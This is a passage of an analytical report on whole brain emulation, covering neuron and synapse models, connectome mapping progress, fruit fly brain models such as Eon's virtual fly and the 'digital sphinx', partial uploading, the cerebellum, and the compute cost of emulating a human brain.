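V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, V_rest is the value V drifts back to, I is the incoming current, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ is the time the charge takes to leak away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. More detailed models add the channels that let charged atoms through the membrane, or divide the cell into several compartments. Researchers have tested such models against recordings for decades and don't much dispute the basic physics.

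With use, synapses weaken or strengthen over seconds. A standard model gives each synapse a pool of resources, and each spike uses a fixed fraction of what is left. If that fraction is one half and spikes come too fast for the pool to refill, each signal is half as strong as the one before. The synapse recovers after a pause. Models of this kind fit laboratory data well.

Over hours, synapses change in ways that last, and this is how brains are thought to store most of what they learn. The best-known rule depends on timing. Let Δt be the time from the sending neuron's spike to the receiving neuron's spike. The synapse's strength w then changes by

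Δw = A·e^(−Δt/τ) if Δt > 0,  Δw = −B·e^(Δt/τ) if Δt < 0

where A and B set the size of the change and τ is now a few tens of milliseconds. A synapse grows stronger if its signal arrives just before the receiving neuron fires, and weaker if it arrives just after. This simple version fails when neurons fire in rapid bursts, as real ones often do. Better versions track groups of spikes or the calcium that flows into the cell, but the underlying chemistry involves long chains of reactions that are difficult to follow in living tissue.

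Over days and weeks, neurons grow new synapses and prune old ones, so the connectome changes. A scan can't show this because it destroys the brain and captures each synapse only once. Researchers would need to image the same synapses repeatedly, which for the most part they can't yet do.

Most large brain models leave out the brain's slow changes and keep every synapse at a fixed strength. Only voltages and short-term synaptic resources vary, and these settle back within seconds. A loop of neurons that keep exciting each other might hold a telephone number for a while, but once the activity dies down, the model returns to its initial state without having learned anything.

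A copy of the lawyer with fixed synapses would know all the law the original knew on the day of the scan. It could perhaps answer a quick question, but it would forget the client's instructions soon after hearing them, and it would never learn its colleagues' names or notice that a statute had changed. Today's language models also run with fixed weights and do much useful work, but they can consult the text of the whole conversation at every step, and a brain keeps no such transcript. An employer could restart the copy for each very short task, or make it write everything down, but neither would give it the career that most of Hanson's predictions assume.

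Researchers have made some progress in modelling learning. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a study led by Columbia University of part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain. The team combined a connectome with other information to produce the most complete account yet of the mechanism of learning in a vertebrate brain. But the account covers only one specialised circuit, which helps the fish process signals, while a human brain learns in many different circuits at once.

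### Where each species stands in late 2026

Researchers have mapped about ten individual worms since 1986 and found that up to 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. Although scientists have been mapping the worm longer than any other animal, BAAIWorm, the most advanced worm model, includes only 136 of its 300 neurons.

The larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons, and its brain is transparent, which makes it the easiest vertebrate to record. Researchers in a project involving Harvard, Janelia Research Campus and Google recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one fish for two hours and then scanned its brain. Schons expected the finished connectome in 2026. By September the team had released a preliminary version of the combined data, but Januszewski and Jain still listed the fully proofread map as upcoming.

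FlyWire, a mapping project hosted at Princeton, published the connectome of a female fruit fly's brain in October 2024, with 139,255 proofread neurons. On September 3, 2026, Janelia, Google and their collaborators published the complete brain and nerve cord of a male in the journal *Cell*, after an earlier release in 2025. It has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, making it the largest connectome of any animal by number of neurons. A map of a female's brain and nerve cord is also available. The nerve cord does the job of a spinal cord. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* describes the male map as seamless between brain and cord, so modellers can follow a signal from the senses to the muscles. The 2024 feeding model uses the FlyWire map, which has no nerve cord.

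The largest densely mapped sample of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 0.2% of the whole brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons, and proofreaders had corrected the axons of around 1,700 of them by January 2025. Current projects aim for 10 mm³, or 2–3% of the brain. The Allen Institute counts a model of 230,000 neurons in one column of visual cortex among the field's achievements. The whole animal has some 70 million neurons.

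The McGovern Institute reports an estimate of 10 to 15 years for a complete map of the mouse brain, whereas Schons sees a path to one in about five years for $100 million. The shorter estimate relies on expansion, barcodes and automated proofreading all working at full scale. Nobody has shown that yet, so the longer estimate looks safer.

The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, about 0.00007% of a brain, that surgeons removed from an epilepsy patient. The scan took up 1.4 petabytes, and when Shapson-Coe and colleagues released it in 2024, people had proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. No current project aims to map a whole human brain at the level of synapses. An international group of X-ray laboratories plans to image one at a resolution of 300 nm, which is enough to locate cells but not to see how they connect.

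### Settling the details in small animals first

Research on the worm also supports the main finding of Zanichelli and colleagues, that data is the bottleneck. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict a worm's brain activity about 20 seconds ahead. The rate at which more data improved the predictions suggests that predicting 180 time steps instead of about 20 would take recordings from about 8,400 worms, and faster computers would not make up for the missing data.

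They propose starting with animals that have fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and small fish. Researchers would record activity, wiring and chemistry in the same individuals, in more detail than a model is likely to need. They could then remove one kind of detail at a time from the model, such as gap junctions or a class of receptor, and see when it stops behaving like the animal. The team estimates this would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Scanning a human brain and only then discovering that the scan had left out something essential would cost many times more.

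Researchers also study small animals to learn how to predict a brain's function from its structure. In a fish, they can check a predicted firing pattern against a recording of nearly every neuron. If the predictions are accurate, researchers can apply the same rules to mammals, whose brains they can scan but never fully record.

The plan is sensible, but the rules may not carry over. Many worm neurons, for example, send smoothly varying signals instead of spikes. Even within a species the evidence is mixed. In one study, training a model on two zebrafish did not improve its predictions for a third, while Wang and colleagues (2025) improved their predictions for mouse visual cortex by pooling data from eight mice. The mouse result suggests that brains of the same species share rules that a model can learn once and reuse. An emulation of the lawyer would depend on that, since most of its numbers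 would have to come from other people's brains.

Small animals are also a poor test of slow learning. A fruit fly lives for 75 days at most and a laboratory mouse for two or three years, so neither can show whether a model's learning rules would stay accurate over a human working life.

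## What the fruit fly models have shown

The adult fruit fly is the best test so far of whether researchers can copy a brain from its wiring. They have its connectome, they can switch chosen types of neuron on or off in living flies, and they can check a model against decades of experiments. If models built from the wiring behaved nothing like flies, Hanson's idea of porting a brain without understanding it would be hard to defend.

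### A brain model with one tuned number

The simplest whole-brain model comes from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. It contains 127,400 neurons from an early release of the FlyWire map, all of them leaky point neurons with identical settings. Each rests at −52 millivolts (mV) and fires at −45 mV. When a neuron fires, the input to each neuron it connects to changes by

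w = s × n × 0.275 mV

where n is the number of synapses between the two, and s is +1 if the sender excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. The team took the signs from software that predicts each neuron's chemical transmitter from microscope images. The input fades within milliseconds, so about 160 excitatory synapses would have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire, or fewer if they act repeatedly.

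The 0.275 is the only number the team tuned. They chose it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would drive a motor neuron called MN9 at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The model was therefore bound to show some feeding response to sugar, but the wiring still mattered. MN9 responded in all 100 runs with the real connection strengths, but in only one of 100 when the team shuffled them at random.

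The other predictions are better evidence, because nobody tuned the model to produce them. The team tested many of them with optogenetics, which uses light to activate or silence neurons in genetically modified flies. The model predicted that activating a class of taste neurons, which earlier work had linked to attraction to salt, would suppress feeding unless the sugar was strong. Activating these neurons in live flies did stop many of them from extending the proboscis to weak sugar water, but not to strong sugar water. The model also predicted that six types of neuron were necessary for the response to water, and silencing five of them did reduce it.

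For grooming, the team studied two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate a neuron that triggers grooming, and imaging in live flies confirmed this. Synapse counts alone would not have predicted the difference, because both groups connect directly to that neuron, with 103 and 78 synapses. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's signal, but nobody had yet tested that explanation in a fly.

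Some of the model's failures probably reflect its simplifications. It wrongly predicted that a neuron type called Phantom would have no effect on feeding. Phantom probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, which the model can't reproduce because its neurons are silent until excited, so there is no activity to inhibit. The model also failed to predict the role of a type called Usnea, which seems to act through neuropeptides, signalling chemicals the model leaves out.

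### What the 91% measures

Shiu and colleagues could check 164 of their model's predictions against experiments, and 91% agreed. Each prediction concerns a narrow question, such as whether activating a certain type of neuron makes the fly extend its proboscis, so the 91% does not measure how much of a fly's behaviour the model reproduces.

Most of the 164 come from a single screen, in which the team activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, in the model and in live flies:

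| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model got 101 of the 106 neuron types right, or 95%. But a model that always answered "no" would have got 92 right, or 87%, because only 14 of the types are involved in lifting the proboscis. It is more impressive that the model found 10 of those 14, with one false alarm. Shiu and colleagues also report an accuracy of 84% without this screen.

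That is a very good result for such a crude model, and it supports Hanson's porting argument. But it covers only parts of two reflex-like behaviours, in one-second simulations. It also depends on an assumption added to the wiring diagram, that glutamate, a common transmitter, always inhibits, though in flies it can also excite. When the team assumed that it excites instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the screen's false alarm rate rose from 1% to 16%.

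### Filling in the missing numbers by training

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) dealt with missing data without giving every neuron the same settings. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The connectome supplied the connections and the relative strengths of many of them. Neurons of the same type shared their settings, which left only 734 unknown numbers. The team found values for these by training the network to detect motion in video clips, assuming that the real circuit does roughly that job.

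Researchers trained 50 versions of the model without using any neural recordings from flies, then compared the ten best with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond mainly to light getting brighter and others to it getting darker. Experimenters had established the preference of 32 types, and the median prediction of the ten models was correct for all of them. The models also correctly predicted which two families of neurons detect the direction of motion.

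Both the real wiring and the training were necessary. Models with the real wiring but random settings predicted direction poorly. Trained models also did badly if the team gave them only the average connections between cell types.

However, the same wiring and the same task didn't always produce the same mechanism. One type of neuron, T4c, responds to upward motion in real flies. In some of the 50 models it responded to upward motion, in others to downward motion, and in the rest to neither. The average error on the video task was 5.297 for the upward group and 5.316 for the downward group, a difference of less than 0.4%. Someone who judged the models only by how well they detected motion could easily pick one that worked the wrong way. A single recording from T4c would show which models had the direction wrong, and would also rule out wrong settings for two of the neurons that feed into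 it.

### Eon's walking fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Eon's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. The 91% comes from the 2024 brain model, which had no body, so it can't measure how accurately the virtual fly behaves.

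Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the system works. The company joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing physics simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. The two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar or dust landing on an antenna, activate the matching sensory neurons.
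2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads the activity of a few chosen output neurons and converts it into commands such as "turn" or "groom".
4. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses next.

Most of the chosen outputs are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. A fly has more than 1,000 of them. Eon used two for steering, one type for forward speed and another for grooming, and it used MN9 as the signal for feeding. Its engineers set by hand how strongly each output affected the body.

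Eon Systems moved the simulated fly's legs with controllers already trained to imitate how real flies walk, so the brain model only had to supply a speed and a direction. In a real fly, circuits in the nerve cord control much of the leg movement, but FlyWire's map doesn't include the nerve cord. The video also shows activity in the visual system, computed with Lappalainen's model, but Eon calls this "decorative" because it has little effect on what the simulated fly does.

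A short script could have produced much the same video by making the fly groom if there was dust, feed if there was sugar, and otherwise walk towards the food. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, published by the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, argues that even a random signal could look like fly behaviour after passing through such a body. The brain model's feeding and grooming circuits had passed earlier tests, so its activity may well have been realistic, but the video can't show whether it was.

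Eon did publish most of these caveats. Andregg wrote in the original announcement that the fly couldn't form long-term memories and that nobody had scanned its body. The technical post, two days later, added that hunger, hormones and learning were largely missing, and that the work didn't prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour. Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon, told The Transmitter (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*) that it was fair to say the system wasn't a full copy of a fly, and that he might prefer the terms "digital twin" or "embodied model".

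Andregg has defended the word "uploaded" by arguing that uploading comes in levels. His argument has some merit, as Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish degrees of detail. But Eon's fly seems to fall short of even their minimal standard, which requires a model to represent the diversity of cell types. The model's neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons. If a partial model counts as an upload, Shiu's team had already uploaded a fly in 2024.

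Eon Systems lists Hanson as an adviser, along with Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap. The advisers didn't all support the announcement. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation, who also advised Eon, said he had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Hanson reposted that comment.

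### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Bingni Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington responded with a deliberately absurd model. They connected a network based on the connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans* to a simulated fly's body. Randomly mixed signals about the position and movement of the fly's legs and body went into the worm's 82 sensory neurons. A separate artificial network used the activity of the worm's motor neurons to control the fly's six legs. The team left the worm network unchanged and trained only the artificial one. They used deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and rewarded the network for matching the movements of real flies.

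The result walked very realistically. Worms have no legs, so the skill must have come from the trained network and the recordings of real flies. The team concluded that nothing about either animal can be learned from the model, and that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain.

The journal *eLife* published the study with three reviews, which welcomed the warning but questioned how far the experiment supported it. One reviewer noted that the team hadn't tried a random network or shuffled the worm's connections, and asked them to do so. Two noted that worms crawl by making rhythmic waves and that walking is rhythmic too, so the trained network might have been using a real rhythm from the worm's circuits. In that case, the model wasn't entirely meaningless. One of the two suspected that a behaviour like visual navigation would be much harder to produce with a worm's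 brain.

The sphinx's artificial network had to learn to walk using the worm's signals, whereas Eon's controllers could already make the fly's body walk before a brain model was connected. In both cases, a trained component produced the walking that viewers found lifelike.

A test is useful only if a bad copy would probably fail it. Suppose a faithful brain model would produce realistic walking 95% of the time, and a wrong one attached to a trained controller would do so 90% of the time. Seeing the fly walk would then multiply the odds that the model is faithful by only 95/90, or about 1.06. Shiu's shuffling test separated real from random wiring far better, because the real wiring passed 100 times out of 100 and the shuffled wiring passed once.

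### Harder tests for a copy

One of the *eLife* reviewers asked how the sphinx's builders could have discovered that it was a bad model if they hadn't known from the start. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested a test to The Transmitter that would partly answer this question. Researchers can check whether a randomly connected network can learn the same behaviour. If it can, the behaviour reveals little about the connectome.

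Most of the demonstrations that followed the release of the male fly's connectome in September 2026 would probably fail that check. *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (Gil, 2026) reported that programmers had it playing Doom and Super Mario 64 within days. Modellers using the new map no longer have to replace the nerve cord with a ready-made controller. But Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find, and concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that most of them don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. Some put a flexible trained network on top of the connectome, and others retrain the connectome itself. The fly that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had learned one track and couldn't play others.

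A model is much less likely to pass by accident when the test is to predict neural activity that the modellers never used. Lappalainen's model predicted such activity well for one part of the brain. Another good test is to reproduce the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity moves round as the fly turns. Shiu and colleagues note that a model similar to theirs, also with simple spiking neurons, has done this. But they don't expect their own model's absolute firing rates to be accurate, so it would fail a strict comparison with recordings across the whole brain.

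Disturbing the brain and the model in the same way can also separate competing theories of how signals spread. Some analyses of the fly connectome find short paths between almost any two neurons, which could mean that signals spread widely. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* instead describes the brain's activity in terms of small, independent circuits, and predicts that stimulating one will have little effect on the rest. Both views fit the same wiring, so only experiments on living flies can decide between them.

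Testing a model in new situations would show whether it behaves like a fly outside the conditions its builders prepared for. A real fly responds to sugar differently when it is hungry than when it is full, but Eon's model responds the same way each time. Modellers could add a hunger setting by hand, so a fairer test would use conditions they hadn't seen in advance.

No published test shows that anyone has copied an individual. The fly whose brain FlyWire mapped was dead, so Shiu's team had to check their predictions in other flies. This works because flies' brains are wired very similarly. Mineault notes that wiring determines much of a fly's behavior, whereas learning shapes much more of the mammalian cortex. To test whether a scan captures what an individual has learned, researchers could train a fly to avoid a smell that other flies like, scan its brain, and see whether a model built from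 the scan also avoids the smell.

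## Partial uploading and what it could produce

The first model that anyone builds from a human brain will almost certainly leave something out. Partial uploading means running a model that copies only some of a brain's parts, processes or detail, and people use the phrase for at least four different shortcuts:

- copying only some regions of the brain
- copying every region, but coarsely
- copying the brain's fast electrical activity, but not the slower changes that let it learn
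- training a neural network to fill in whatever researchers couldn't measure

Real projects mix them. Eon's fly, for instance, couldn't learn and relied on ready-made controllers for its legs. A partial copy's place in Hanson's economy would depend on whether it could do a paid job, and for how long. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* grades models separately on how much of a personality they reproduce and on how long they can learn. The learning grades range from not at all, through seconds and days, to years. An employer could accept a low personality grade, but most jobs need learning that lasts for days or longer.

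### Coarse copies and copies that can't learn

A copy can simplify the brain's cells or its wiring. The 2024 fruit fly model had very crude neurons but precise wiring, and it still predicted feeding reflexes well. Imprecise wiring is a bigger problem. If a scan shows only how strongly each patch of cortex connects to the others, researchers have to guess the individual synapses, which probably hold most of what the lawyer learned in law school. The copy would be a generic human brain with no legal training, so it couldn't do the lawyer's job. With the right learning rules, researchers might be able to raise and educate it, but that would take years of simulated experience and produce a different person.

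A copy with precise wiring but fixed synapses would soon lose track of what it was doing. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that such a copy might be accurate for one second, or perhaps 30, but not for ten minutes. The post guesses that a human emulation that stayed accurate for one minute would be about as useful as today's language models.

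To see how long a copy must last to be worth hiring, suppose an employer restarts it from the same saved state every T hours, and the copy needs h hours to read the case file each time. The share of its time available for useful work is 1 − h/T. If reading takes two hours, a copy that lasts eight hours spends 75% of its time working, while one that lasts two and a half hours spends 20%. The employer could save the copy after it has read the file and start every session from that state, but this works only if the copy can remember the file.

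In the comments on the post, someone asked how long copies would have to last for a large organisation of them to "save the world" from dangerous AI within five years. The author was sceptical of two minutes and of 30 minutes, found five to ten hours plausible, and thought a month was probably enough. Copies that lasted 30 seconds couldn't tell good work from bad, so the organisation would either accept some terrible work or reject nearly everything. These are guesses about a far harder task than drafting contracts. Still, a memory that lasts for hours depends on lasting changes in synapses, so even a copy that worked for only a day would need a good part of the learning rules that modellers find hardest.

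### Filling the gaps by training

Lappalainen's team dealt with missing measurements in the fly's visual system by training their model on a task. In *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, Gwern proposes a similar approach for an entire brain, with a neural-network module for each region. Each module would learn to reproduce its region's data, and together the modules would also learn to match coarse measurements of the whole brain, such as electrical activity recorded through the scalp.

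This kind of partial copy is probably the easiest to employ, because developers can keep training it until it does the job. It could also last, if training gave it a workable way to learn. But training on job performance rewards whatever works, whether or not the lawyer's brain did it that way. Some of Lappalainen's models ended up with neurons tuned to the wrong direction of motion for this reason. The LessWrong post describes a hypothetical copy that is just like a human for 30 seconds and then slowly becomes more alien, because its learning rules came from machine learning.

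Such a worker might draft good contracts. But Hanson's predictions about how copied people would trust each other or age would be much less reliable, because they depend on the copies having human psychology. And if training supplies most of the ability, an employer may do better to skip the brain scan and train an ordinary AI.

### Leaving out the cerebellum

The cerebellum, a structure under the back of the brain, is best known for coordinating movement. *Small but Mighty* (Fiez and Stoodley, 2024) estimates that it has over 50 billion neurons. The whole brain has 86 billion, so a copy without a cerebellum would have at most 42% of the original's neurons, far below the 90% that the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* requires of a "whole brain" model. Yet some people born without a cerebellum, a rare condition called cerebellar agenesis, live fairly ordinary lives.

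Michigan Public's *A Man's Incomplete Brain Reveals Cerebellum's Role In Thought And Emotion* (2015) describes Jonathan Keleher, a 33-year-old who lived on his own and had an office job. He spoke in a distinctive way, walked slightly awkwardly, and lacked the balance to ride a bicycle. According to Hamilton's *Clues To Autism, Schizophrenia Emerge From Cerebellum Research*, he has a very good long-term memory and is good at routine and with people, but he struggles with abstract thought.

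An older case is a man known only as H.C., who died around 1940. A 1994 review found no evidence about how well he could move. Boyd (2010) later found his death certificate, which gives his occupation as manual labourer. *The neural underpinnings of cognitive and postural profile of a young adult* describes a milder case, a man with a shrunken cerebellum who worked as a waiter for several years, then started a business and became president of a football club.

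These cases probably aren't typical. NeuWriteSD's *No Cerebellum, No Problem* (2014) says perhaps two dozen cases have been reported, most with mild intellectual disability and some trouble with movement and speech. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* notes that high mortality leaves few living patients to study, and that patients usually have small remnants of the cerebellum. Fiez and Stoodley call it a "neuromyth" that people can develop normally without a cerebellum. They write that every well-studied case showed signs of both motor and cognitive impairment.

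A bigger problem with applying these cases to emulation is that Keleher's brain developed without a cerebellum, so the rest of it had a whole childhood to adapt. The lawyer's brain developed relying on a cerebellum, so deleting it from the scan would be more like sudden damage in adulthood, which can be disabling. BlueSci (2014) describes the outlook after such damage as vastly different from that of people born without a cerebellum.

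Some of the damage wouldn't matter to an emulated lawyer, who has no need to ride a bicycle and could leave walking to software. But Fiez and Stoodley argue that the cerebellum also helps people predict what comes next in a conversation and learn from a few tries. They point out that adults with cerebellar damage can score in the normal range on many tests but still be unable to perform at their best or pick up new information easily. That would be a serious handicap in Hanson's economy, where an employer could hire complete copies of the best lawyers instead.

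The savings would be modest too. The cerebellum takes up about a tenth of the brain's volume, and imaging costs depend mostly on volume, so leaving it out might cut the cost of a $100 billion scan to $90 billion. The case reports are good evidence that neuron counts are a poor guide to what a mind needs, but they give no reason to think that engineers could remove a region from an adult's brain and still have a competitive worker.

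### How accurate a worker has to be

An emulation should need less fidelity to be a useful worker than to let the original person survive. A client who hires the lawyer's copy wants a good contract, and might be satisfied with a copy that had forgotten its childhood and lost its sense of humour. The same copy could badly disappoint a lawyer who hoped to live on as the copy with their memories, attachments and character intact.

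Employers also have options that someone hoping to survive doesn't. They could build versions with different settings, try them all at work and keep the best. When a copy started to drift, they could restore an earlier saved state.

The usual reply is that small chemical changes alter personality and learning. Antidepressants, sedatives and a change to one amino acid in a single enzyme all have such effects. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that uploading someone might well produce a person who is "effectively drunk or insane".

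These examples are strong evidence that personal survival requires getting the chemistry right, but weaker evidence that the ability to work does, because many people hold demanding jobs while taking antidepressants, and so do people with either version of the enzyme. The effects of sedatives on memory are more worrying, and lack of sleep also badly disrupts the process that makes memories last. Drugs also act on a brain whose other chemistry still works. According to the memo, wrong learning rules might push an emulation into states that no living brain can reach, and experience with medicated people would be no guide to those.

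A lot depends on whether errors in the copy cancel out or compound. The commenter on the LessWrong post thought that errors resembling random noise might cancel out, while subtly wrong memories could do much more harm. The post's author expected whole processes to be missing or distorted, which would be worse than noise. A copy might then fail to form new concepts or to feel dread when it should.

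Suppose an employer can tolerate errors in a copied mind 100 times larger than those acceptable to someone hoping to survive as one. If errors start near zero and grow by a fixed amount each week, the looser standard makes the copy usable for 100 times as long. If they double every week, it adds only about 6.6 weeks (log₂ 100). Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. A lower standard therefore helps most with short tasks, where the employer can restart a tested copy before it drifts far. It helps much less with a career, partly because an employer can't check how a copy behaves after ten years of experience without first giving it that experience.

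### Partial copies as a source of AI

Partial copies could also undermine the emulation route by helping people build AI that is modelled partly on the brain but isn't a copy of any person. This worry goes back at least to the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At workshops held after its annual Singularity Summit, participants agreed that they wished uploads could come before AI. But they feared that the neuroscience required for uploads would first enable "neuromorphic" AI, with neither a human upbringing nor human emotions. Others in the same circles expected programmers to use partial uploads as tools for building better tools, until an AI could take over the work of improving them.

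In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, cites a report from the 2011 Summit as an example of the traditional view that achieving whole brain emulation before AI would be desirable but unrealistic.

The 2026 LessWrong post gives the fullest version of the objection:

1. A complete human emulation would be valuable. It would have roughly human values, and by making itself smarter it might be able to protect humanity from dangerous AI.
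2. Researchers won't get there in one jump. Some regions, cell types and timescales are much easier to measure and model than others, so partial emulations will come first.
3. Some of these will capture things that make human brains powerful, such as the way neurons learn. If none did, the project would still be far from its goal.
4. AI developers are better equipped than anyone else to turn such pieces into capable systems. They could take an emulated mouse brain, multiply its cortex and train the result.
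5. That system would have some of a brain's abilities without the full set of human drives, because it is easier to make something useful than to make it human.

The author concludes that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem would do harm, and that a serious project would most likely end up in that range. This conclusion also depends on the premise that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity. Someone who rejects that premise can still accept steps 2 to 4, which are enough to challenge Hanson's scenario because they imply that AI built from pieces of brains would reach the job market before complete emulations.

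A secret project might avoid the problem, but it would be hard to keep secret for the many years it would need. Researchers could try to copy the brain without understanding it, but anyone who can copy a whole brain could copy a piece of cortex first. They could also leave out learning, but then they would lose most of what makes an emulation useful.

Hanson's porting argument offers a partial defence, because if people can copy a brain without learning how it thinks, they will have few ideas to pass on to AI developers. In a comment on the post, Byrnes argues that copying without understanding is impractical. He writes that even the fastest modern computer couldn't run the 1972 video game Pong in real time by simulating each transistor. In any case, step 4 doesn't require much understanding, since developers already enlarge and train systems they can't explain.

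Step 4 is still the weakest step. The author admits that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and attributes this to how little neuroscientists have worked out. Nobody has shown that a multiplied mouse cortex would be smarter than a mouse. Another commenter pointed out that researchers can read every activation inside a language model and still have no theory of intelligence. Investors are willing to fund brain-based approaches, though. According to the post, a company called Flourish has $500 million and employs a neuroscientist who wants to find the brain's "core algorithm", and a group called Astera Neuro has a similar plan and similar funding.

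The same commenter argued that any leak would hardly matter, because AI companies are making rapid progress without help from brains. The author replied that the case for emulation assumes an emulated human could do something AI can't. Well before the project succeeded, much of that ability would be in a computer, where AI developers could access it.

This is a good reply, and it also applies to Hanson's scenario, because his emulations earn wages only while they can do work that AI can't do as cheaply. The reply would fail if the valuable ability appeared only when all the parts of a brain worked together. The author thinks that unlikely, and the fact that some people can work with large parts of their brains missing suggests the same.

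### Is mapping the wiring an exception?

Byrnes agrees that a project aimed at a true human emulation would produce dangerous capabilities along the way. But he defends connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, because he thinks understanding the source of innate human drives could help with alignment, the problem of getting AI to want what its makers intend. He calls this source the "Steering Subsystem" and describes it as a few thousand distinct groups of neurons that do particular things, such as tracking loneliness. The cortex, in his view, runs one fairly uniform learning method, and working it out would instead help people build powerful AI.

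A connectome would help more with the drives than with the cortex. It is a snapshot, so it shows more about what an animal has learned than about how it learns, and neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex. Research on the drives is much slower. Byrnes says specialists carefully characterise about ten of the neuron groups a year, and at that pace 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A map of the whole brain would help them choose which to study first.

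Marblestone and Payne note in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that the cubic-millimetre samples mapped so far come from the cortex and omit the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour.

The post is less sure about connectomics than about emulation, but points out that an emulation project would also have to map the cortex, and that publishing a connectome would probably make partial emulations easier to build. Byrnes's distinction seems reasonable for a wiring diagram alone, but it does little to support Hanson's route. A working emulation also needs the cortex's learning rules, and Byrnes wrote in 2023 that he hoped people would reverse-engineer the cortex later rather than sooner.

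### A day per 100 million dollars

The author of the 2026 memo tried to put a number on the danger by estimating how much $100 million spent on emulation before AGI would speed up AI. The calculation multiplies two fractions. F₁ is the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, and F₂ is the size of the investment relative to a year's worldwide spending on relevant neuroscience:

acceleration = F₁ × F₂ × 1 year = 0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

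The low and high estimates are 0.2 and 4 days. The 3% for F₁ is a judgement based partly on history. Of the 20 major deep learning advances the memo lists, only two, the neural network itself and a design for processing images, have a strong link to neuroscience. Thirteen have no link, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The memo gives zero as the single most likely value for F₁.

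The memo's high estimate is based on a 20% chance per decade that neuroscientists make a breakthrough that brings AI forward by five years. The expected speedup is therefore one year per decade, or an F₁ of 10%.

This is convincing for ordinary research at today's scale. But the formula treats every dollar of relevant neuroscience as equally useful to AI developers. It implies that Flourish's $500 million would speed up AI by about four days, even if all of it went to looking for the brain's learning algorithm. If a well-aimed $100 million had a 1% chance of finding an insight that brought AI forward by five years, the expected acceleration would be 18 days. The LessWrong argument is also mainly about projects that get close to success, and no past neuroscience project has, so past neuroscience is a poor guide to them.

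The estimate also assumes that AI research continues at full speed. The most obvious way for emulation to come first is for governments to halt that research, but ideas from brain research could then become one of the main remaining sources of AI progress. The LessWrong author similarly warns that emulation research during a pause would amount to covert research on AI algorithms.

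## What it would cost to run an emulated person

Suppose researchers solved these problems and had a complete, accurate model of the lawyer's brain. The copy could hold a job only if its work were worth more than the computer time it used. The 2026 memo's central estimate is that one emulation running at human speed would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. Renting them would cost about $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 an hour for a senior human professional.

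### What the computer does at each step

A detailed brain model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so one second of brain time takes 10,000 steps. At each step the computer has to:

1. update the voltage of all 86 billion neurons
2. find the neurons that have just fired and notify every chip that holds one of their targets
3. fetch the data for each synapse that receives a spike, and add its effect to the target neuron
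4. adjust any synapses that are tiring, recovering or learning
5. wait for every chip to finish before starting the next step.

Simulating a single synapse takes very little arithmetic. Getting its data to the right place in time is harder, because each neuron's few thousand targets are scattered across the machine.

In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest human-scale simulation so far, with 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. The average message between processes was 357 bytes, and sending messages that small uses about 4% of a network link's capacity. The team bundled messages and sent many early, but the program still reached only about 1% of the nodes' theoretical peak arithmetic speed. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and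 colleagues (2025) also identify communication between nodes as the main bottleneck in large networks of simple neurons.

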